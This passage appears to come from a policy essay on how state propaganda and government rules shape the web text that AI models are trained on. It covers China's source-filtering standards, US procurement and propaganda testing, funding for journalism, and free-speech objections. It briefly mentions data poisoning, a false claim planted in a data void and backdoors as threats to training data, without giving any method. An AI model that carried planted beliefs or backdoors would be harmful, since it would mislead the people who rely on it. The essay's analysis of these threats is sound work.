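In Europe, twenty-four organisations have signed a declaration asking public authorities to treat crawling, storing and indexing the web as public infrastructure, according to Masanès (2026), in *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control*. Six of them agreed the text in Berlin in October 2026. Masanès, whose organisation is one of the signatories, criticises Europe for spending tens of billions of euros of public money on AI while neither funding nor governing the web data it relies on. A public crawl could record where each page came from and keep old versions, which would help developers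 notice sudden floods and altered pages. But a public crawl alone would still collect the same state media that is free to read as other crawls do.

Money for independent articles would have the most effect where there is the least text. A hundred articles would be a tiny share of everything written in English about Gaza, but they could outnumber everything else written in Uyghur about a provincial official. They would also help against a false claim planted in a data void, though not against a backdoor.

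A government that funds journalism might expect friendly coverage, so most schemes would need an independent body to award the grants. Funding can also stop. The United States paid for years of independent Uyghur journalism through Radio Free Asia, then cut the broadcaster's funding in 2025, and it stopped producing news at the end of that October. Even if the service resumes, the articles its reporters would have written in the meantime will be missing from the text available to train AI models.

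### Rules on what models may learn and say

China regulates training data directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and their developers to use lawful sources. To apply these rules, a technical document from 2024 requires developers to check a sample of each source before collecting text from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal or unhealthy". This includes text that subverts state power or damages the nation's honour. Developers also may not use anything that Chinese law requires internet companies to block. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 continues this approach.

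Sampling a source before collecting millions of pages from it is sound practice for any developer, and it would catch a crude poisoning attempt. But because of the list of forbidden content, an exile newspaper would probably fail the check however accurate it was. In the protest example, the rule removes all 40 independent articles and leaves the government with 100 percent of the coverage, which no amount of flooding could achieve. Many Chinese models are available for anyone to download, so the effects extend beyond China.

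The US federal government has used its purchasing power to influence language models rather than regulating their training data. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological bias. The White House budget office followed with instructions for agencies in December 2025. The order is much less restrictive than China's rules because companies can still sell any model to other customers. But a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to sell everyone one model that satisfies the White House rather than make two versions.

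The US also tests foreign models for propaganda. Its AI Action Plan, published the same month as the order, directed the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That September the department's AI centre reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. Tests like this let a government warn people without controlling what goes into a model. Their results would be more convincing if the same body also tested American models for American slant.

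### The free-speech objection

Democracies also publish to persuade. The BBC World Service and Voice of America exist partly to build goodwill abroad, and American health agencies have shaped what chatbots tell parents in dozens of countries about vaccination. A rule against government influence on models would cover all of these, while a rule against propaganda would require someone to define the word. Waight and colleagues avoid the term in their paper because people use it as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose.

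People also have a right to read foreign propaganda. In 1965, the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The case concerned a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. A scholar of Chinese politics might reasonably want a chatbot trained on its present-day equivalents. Training a model on text is different from delivering it to someone who requested it, but a government that ordered developers to remove Chinese state media from their training data would restrict what Americans can learn from a legal product.

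In April 2026 the EU sanctioned Euromore, a media company based in Belgium, partly because its editorial line "consistently converges" with Russian talking points, according to Global Sanctions' *EU adds 2 entities to Russia hybrid threats sanctions list* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *EU’s hybrid threats sanctions list grows to 88 names* reports that the EU also considers Euromore part of an informal Russian propaganda network. The second reason is much better than the first, because plenty of people agree with a foreign government without working for it. Sanctions should depend on evidence that a government funds or directs the outlet. At least Euromore can challenge the decision in court, as RT's French channel did, unsuccessfully, in 2022.

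Governments have misused even the milder measures. Georgia's version of the American registration act came into force in May 2025, and it threatens independent newsrooms that depend on foreign grants. If they close, models will have less independent Georgian text to learn from, and the government's share of that text will grow. In the United States, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four AI companies in July 2025 because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. An official with the power to remove "foreign propaganda" from corpora could likewise stretch the term to cover text the government dislikes.

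This is a strong argument against letting governments delete text from corpora, but a weaker one against the other measures. xAI argues in its lawsuit that disclosure is compelled speech, but telling the public which websites a model learned from doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. Nor does paying for more journalism, although unfair grants can distort the market. Where a government does order text removed, it could at least be required to publish the list of sites and its reasons, so that journalists and courts could check them. The EU's current template would not reveal such an order, because it doesn't require companies to disclose how they select their data.
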